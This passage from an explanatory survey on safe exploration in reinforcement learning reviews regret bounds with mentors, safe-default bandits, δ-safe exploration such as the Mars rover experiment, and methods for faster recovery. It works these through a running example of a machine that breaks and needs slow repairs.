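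Recovery time appears in neither bound because the proof treats every shift in the next-state probabilities away from the mentor's as if it could lose all the reward. It adds up the shifts caused by the learner's actions and multiplies the total by T. Using "fast" once instead of "careful" shifts the probabilities by 0.001, so over 10,000 steps the proof allows for a loss of up to 10 points, however long repairs take. The expected loss from a breakdown is about 9 points per use if repairs take a million steps, but only 0.009 if they take ten.

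This generality comes with a slow rate. Even with L, d, σ and the hidden constant all set to 1, the regret bound falls below T only after about 12,000 steps in one dimension, 40 million in two and 10²⁰ in five. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that an initial set of data could improve them. At 10,000 steps, the bound is therefore uninformative even in one dimension, and the argument for using a mentor has to be based on what the mentor knows about the machine.

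The learner also inherits the mentor's caution, because on its own it takes only actions that the mentor has recommended in a similar state. If the mentor always plays "careful" on a machine with ten-step repairs, the learner has zero regret by this definition but earns 0.09 less per step than it would by playing "fast".

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows that a learner can improve on its advisor if the advisor never enters a trap and chooses the best long-run action with at least some minimum probability. The learner keeps a finite list of candidate MDPs, each paired with a guess about the advisor's behaviour. It defers to the advisor whenever any remaining candidate implies that the advisor would never take the action the learner is considering.

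Kosoy's bound depends on recovery time through a quantity closely related to the bias span. When repairs take a million steps, that quantity is about 900,000. With two candidates, two actions, and an advisor that chooses the best action just over half the time, the bound is then vacuous for effective horizons up to about 160 million steps, even if its unspecified constant is set to 1.

Slow recovery also undermines the condition on the advisor. Kosoy counts an action as entering a trap only if it lowers the achievable value in the limit of an infinite horizon. When ε is positive, "fast" does not lower that value, so an advisor who regularly breaks a machine that takes a million steps to repair still meets the condition. An owner with 10,000 steps left would have to require separately that the advisor avoid breakdowns.

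In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, the learner instead requests rollouts, which are sample runs of a policy it specifies. In a large class of MDPs with traps, its regret is of order √T and it needs only about ln(T) rollout steps. Plaut and colleagues point out that this regret bound contains a parameter specific to each MDP, whereas their own bound holds for every MDP that meets their assumptions.

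### Falling back on a safe default

When no mentor is available, a learner may still have an action it knows is harmless. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies this case as a bandit problem. At each step the learner sees a situation x, again a point in n-dimensional space, and either abstains or commits to an existing policy. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while the reward for committing is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, and it is positive at the origin, which represents the most familiar situation.

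Their algorithm abstains whenever x is farther than about ln(T) from the origin. It divides the region inside into small cubes and commits in each cube until the data show that committing there is harmful. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its expected regret is at most of order

(L + s²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·Pr(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where s measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the reward that the learner may miss by abstaining in unfamiliar situations. Both terms are sublinear, but the first alone exceeds T for about 24 million steps in one dimension, with L + s² and the hidden constant set to 1.

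Liaw and Plaut also prove that a safe default is not always enough to guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose every situation lies at distance T from the origin, and the reward for committing is either 1 everywhere or 1 − L·‖x‖. A learner that never commits misses a total reward of T if the reward is 1 everywhere, and a learner that commits even once loses L·T − 1 if it is 1 − L·‖x‖. No algorithm can therefore guarantee sublinear regret. A companion result shows that caution is also necessary. If the average distance from the origin is infinite, there is a reward function for which any algorithm that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret.

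A bandit has no states to recover from, so it can represent recovery time only as the size of a loss. This suits slow recovery quite well. Liaw and Plaut remark that an error in their model is irreparable only for a fixed horizon T, because any given loss becomes tolerable when T is large enough. Likewise, a breakdown that takes a million steps to repair is irreparable only for a fixed T.

The distance assumption fits the repair example less well. With L = 1 and 10,000 steps, committing inside the trusted region can lose at most about nine points at a time, and a loss of 8,955 can occur only in situations nearly a thousand times as far away. The model therefore requires dangerous situations to look unfamiliar, but the Working state looks the same whether or not "fast" is about to break the machine.

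### Exploring only where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let the learner explore without a mentor, provided that it can probably get back. The learner starts with a belief about the transition probabilities. Somebody may recall it to its home state at a random time, and an exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy such that

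Pr(the learner eventually reaches home after the recall) ≥ δ

The probability covers the learner's uncertainty about the MDP as well as chance. A single return policy has to work across all the MDPs the learner considers possible, because knowing that a way back exists doesn't help a learner that can't tell which way it is.

Replacing a belief over several models with their average can also be dangerous. Suppose a machine either repairs itself with probability 0.5 at each step, taking two steps on average, or never repairs itself, and the two cases are equally likely. The averaged model has a repair probability of 0.25 per step, which makes eventual repair certain, but the true chance of repair is one half.

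Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is efficient to check. They plan with the average probabilities but subtract a penalty for uncertainty. Their algorithm first finds the policy most likely to return, then the best exploration policy that keeps this likelihood high enough.

Their experiment shows how much an agent can lose by being cautious. They simulated a rover exploring 2 square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could not get out of a steep crater. They measured how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map.

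| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the cautious rovers, the one with the 0.70 requirement learned nearly five times as much as the one with the 0.98 requirement. Requiring a guaranteed return made safe exploration impossible.

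This definition is useless against slow recovery because it only requires that the learner can return "eventually". On the machine with million-step repairs, return is certain in the long run, so every policy is safe at every level. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version in which the learner must be able to return within H steps. With H at 10,000, a learner in Broken has only a 1 percent chance of returning in time, so the constraint can rule out some policies.

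The owner still has to choose δ with the stakes in mind. The trial in the first table leaves a 99.01 percent chance of timely return, so it passes at δ = 0.99 even though it loses 40 points on average. To refuse every trial with the same potential gain and a negative net value, the owner would need a δ of about 0.9945.

Later methods are faster but assume more. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) gives similar guarantees that the learner can return, with less computation. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, reduce computation further with an algorithm that updates its estimates in constant time. The learner enters only states that are almost certainly safe and from which it can get back through other safe states. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the tolerated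 chance of failure, it never enters an unsafe state. In tests that included real Martian terrain, it found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method, with no safety violations.

This guarantee also requires only eventual return, but here that implies a time limit because actions have fixed outcomes. The shortest way back never visits a state twice, so it takes no more steps than there are states. Murali and colleagues also define return within n steps, which a designer could use to set a tighter limit. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows random movement, such as a rover skidding on sand.

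Both methods assume the learner knows where its actions lead, or the probabilities of where they lead, and has to discover only which places are dangerous. In the repair example, by contrast, the owner knows that Broken is bad, and the learner has to discover whether an action leads there.

### Making recovery faster

Dai points out that whether a change is irreversible depends on what the agent can do. A broken glass stays broken if the agent has only glue. Better equipment can therefore turn a near-irreversible mistake into a temporary one.

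Suppose the owner can buy a repair kit that cuts the average repair from a million steps to 1,000. The trial's expected loss drops from 90 to 9, and its net value rises from −40 to +41. For this one trial, the kit is worth up to 41 points, not the 81 it takes off the expected loss, because the owner would refuse the trial without it.

A technician who charges only when called can be far more expensive. If the technician also repairs the machine in 1,000 steps on average and charges c points, the trial is worthwhile when

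0.01 × (900 + c) < 50

so c can be as high as 4,100. Once the machine has broken, calling saves about 8,055 points, so it is worth paying up to that much. With a fee of 6,000, the owner should refuse the trial but call the technician if the machine breaks for some other reason.

*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) proposes the same kind of pricing for a robot arm that practises moving a cube to a tray and back. Its scheduler would subtract penalties for time, joint movement and human help from the value of each success, and could call for help as one of its actions. So far the scheduler has only been replayed on recorded data. On the real robot, Telrandhe and Sharma compared a rule that keeps trying while the cube is within reach with one that also calls for help after two failures in a row. The second rule asked for help twice as often per success and did not reduce the time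 lost to failures. Failures did not cluster, and after a failed attempt to place the cube, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13. The comparison covers only 51 minutes of robot time, but it illustrates that a limit on retries helps only when a failure makes the next one more likely.

A robot can also learn to undo its mistakes. *Leave no Trace* (2017) trains a second policy to return the robot to its starting position, and interrupts an attempt when returning starts to look unlikely. On one simulated task, a more cautious threshold for interrupting reduced manual resets by 33 percent with almost no loss of reward. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains the learner to recognise irreversible states, so that it can avoid them and call for help when it is stuck.

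Software agents can often recover faster if a copy was saved beforehand. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt, which helps the agent avoid repeating it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested recovery with files, databases and web browsers, and found that recovery depends on what was saved, what changed afterwards and which recovery route the agent uses. An owner should therefore test a recovery tool before using its advertised speed in the break-even calculation.

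### Whether caution prevents useful learning

A learner can treat slow recovery as a trap and still make discoveries. A rule that forbids all risk would prevent them, as the Mars experiment shows, but the break-even calculation allows some risk even when the trap is real. With the same potential gain, a trial with a 0.5 percent chance of permanent breakdown is worth running, because on average it loses 45 points and gains 50.

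The value of a discovery also grows with the number of places it can be used. An owner with two identical machines can try the unknown action on one and, if it works, use it on both. The expected gain doubles to 100 points while the expected loss stays at 90, so the trial is worthwhile even though repairs take a million steps.

The objection holds for long horizons, where a breakdown causes only a small fraction of the loss that a trap would. Anyone who adopts the trap rule for a short run therefore has to reconsider it if the run is extended.

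### Whether mentors and safe defaults assume away the problem

The opposite objection is that a learner with a mentor or a safe default already has the knowledge it was supposed to acquire. This is partly unavoidable, because no learner can have low regret on both the breakable machine and its harmless twin by experience alone. It needs some information from another source.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that even with a mentor who could always avoid a catastrophe, a learner in general either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause one. The learner can become self-sufficient only if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. The paper's algorithm, like the later one, needs to measure accurately how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that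 reliably recognising unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem, and much of the original difficulty remains there.

A safe default requires less knowledge. If the owner knows only that "careful" is harmless and gives a reward of 0.9, a learner that always plays it loses at most 0.1 per step, or 1,000 points over 10,000 steps, however long repairs take.
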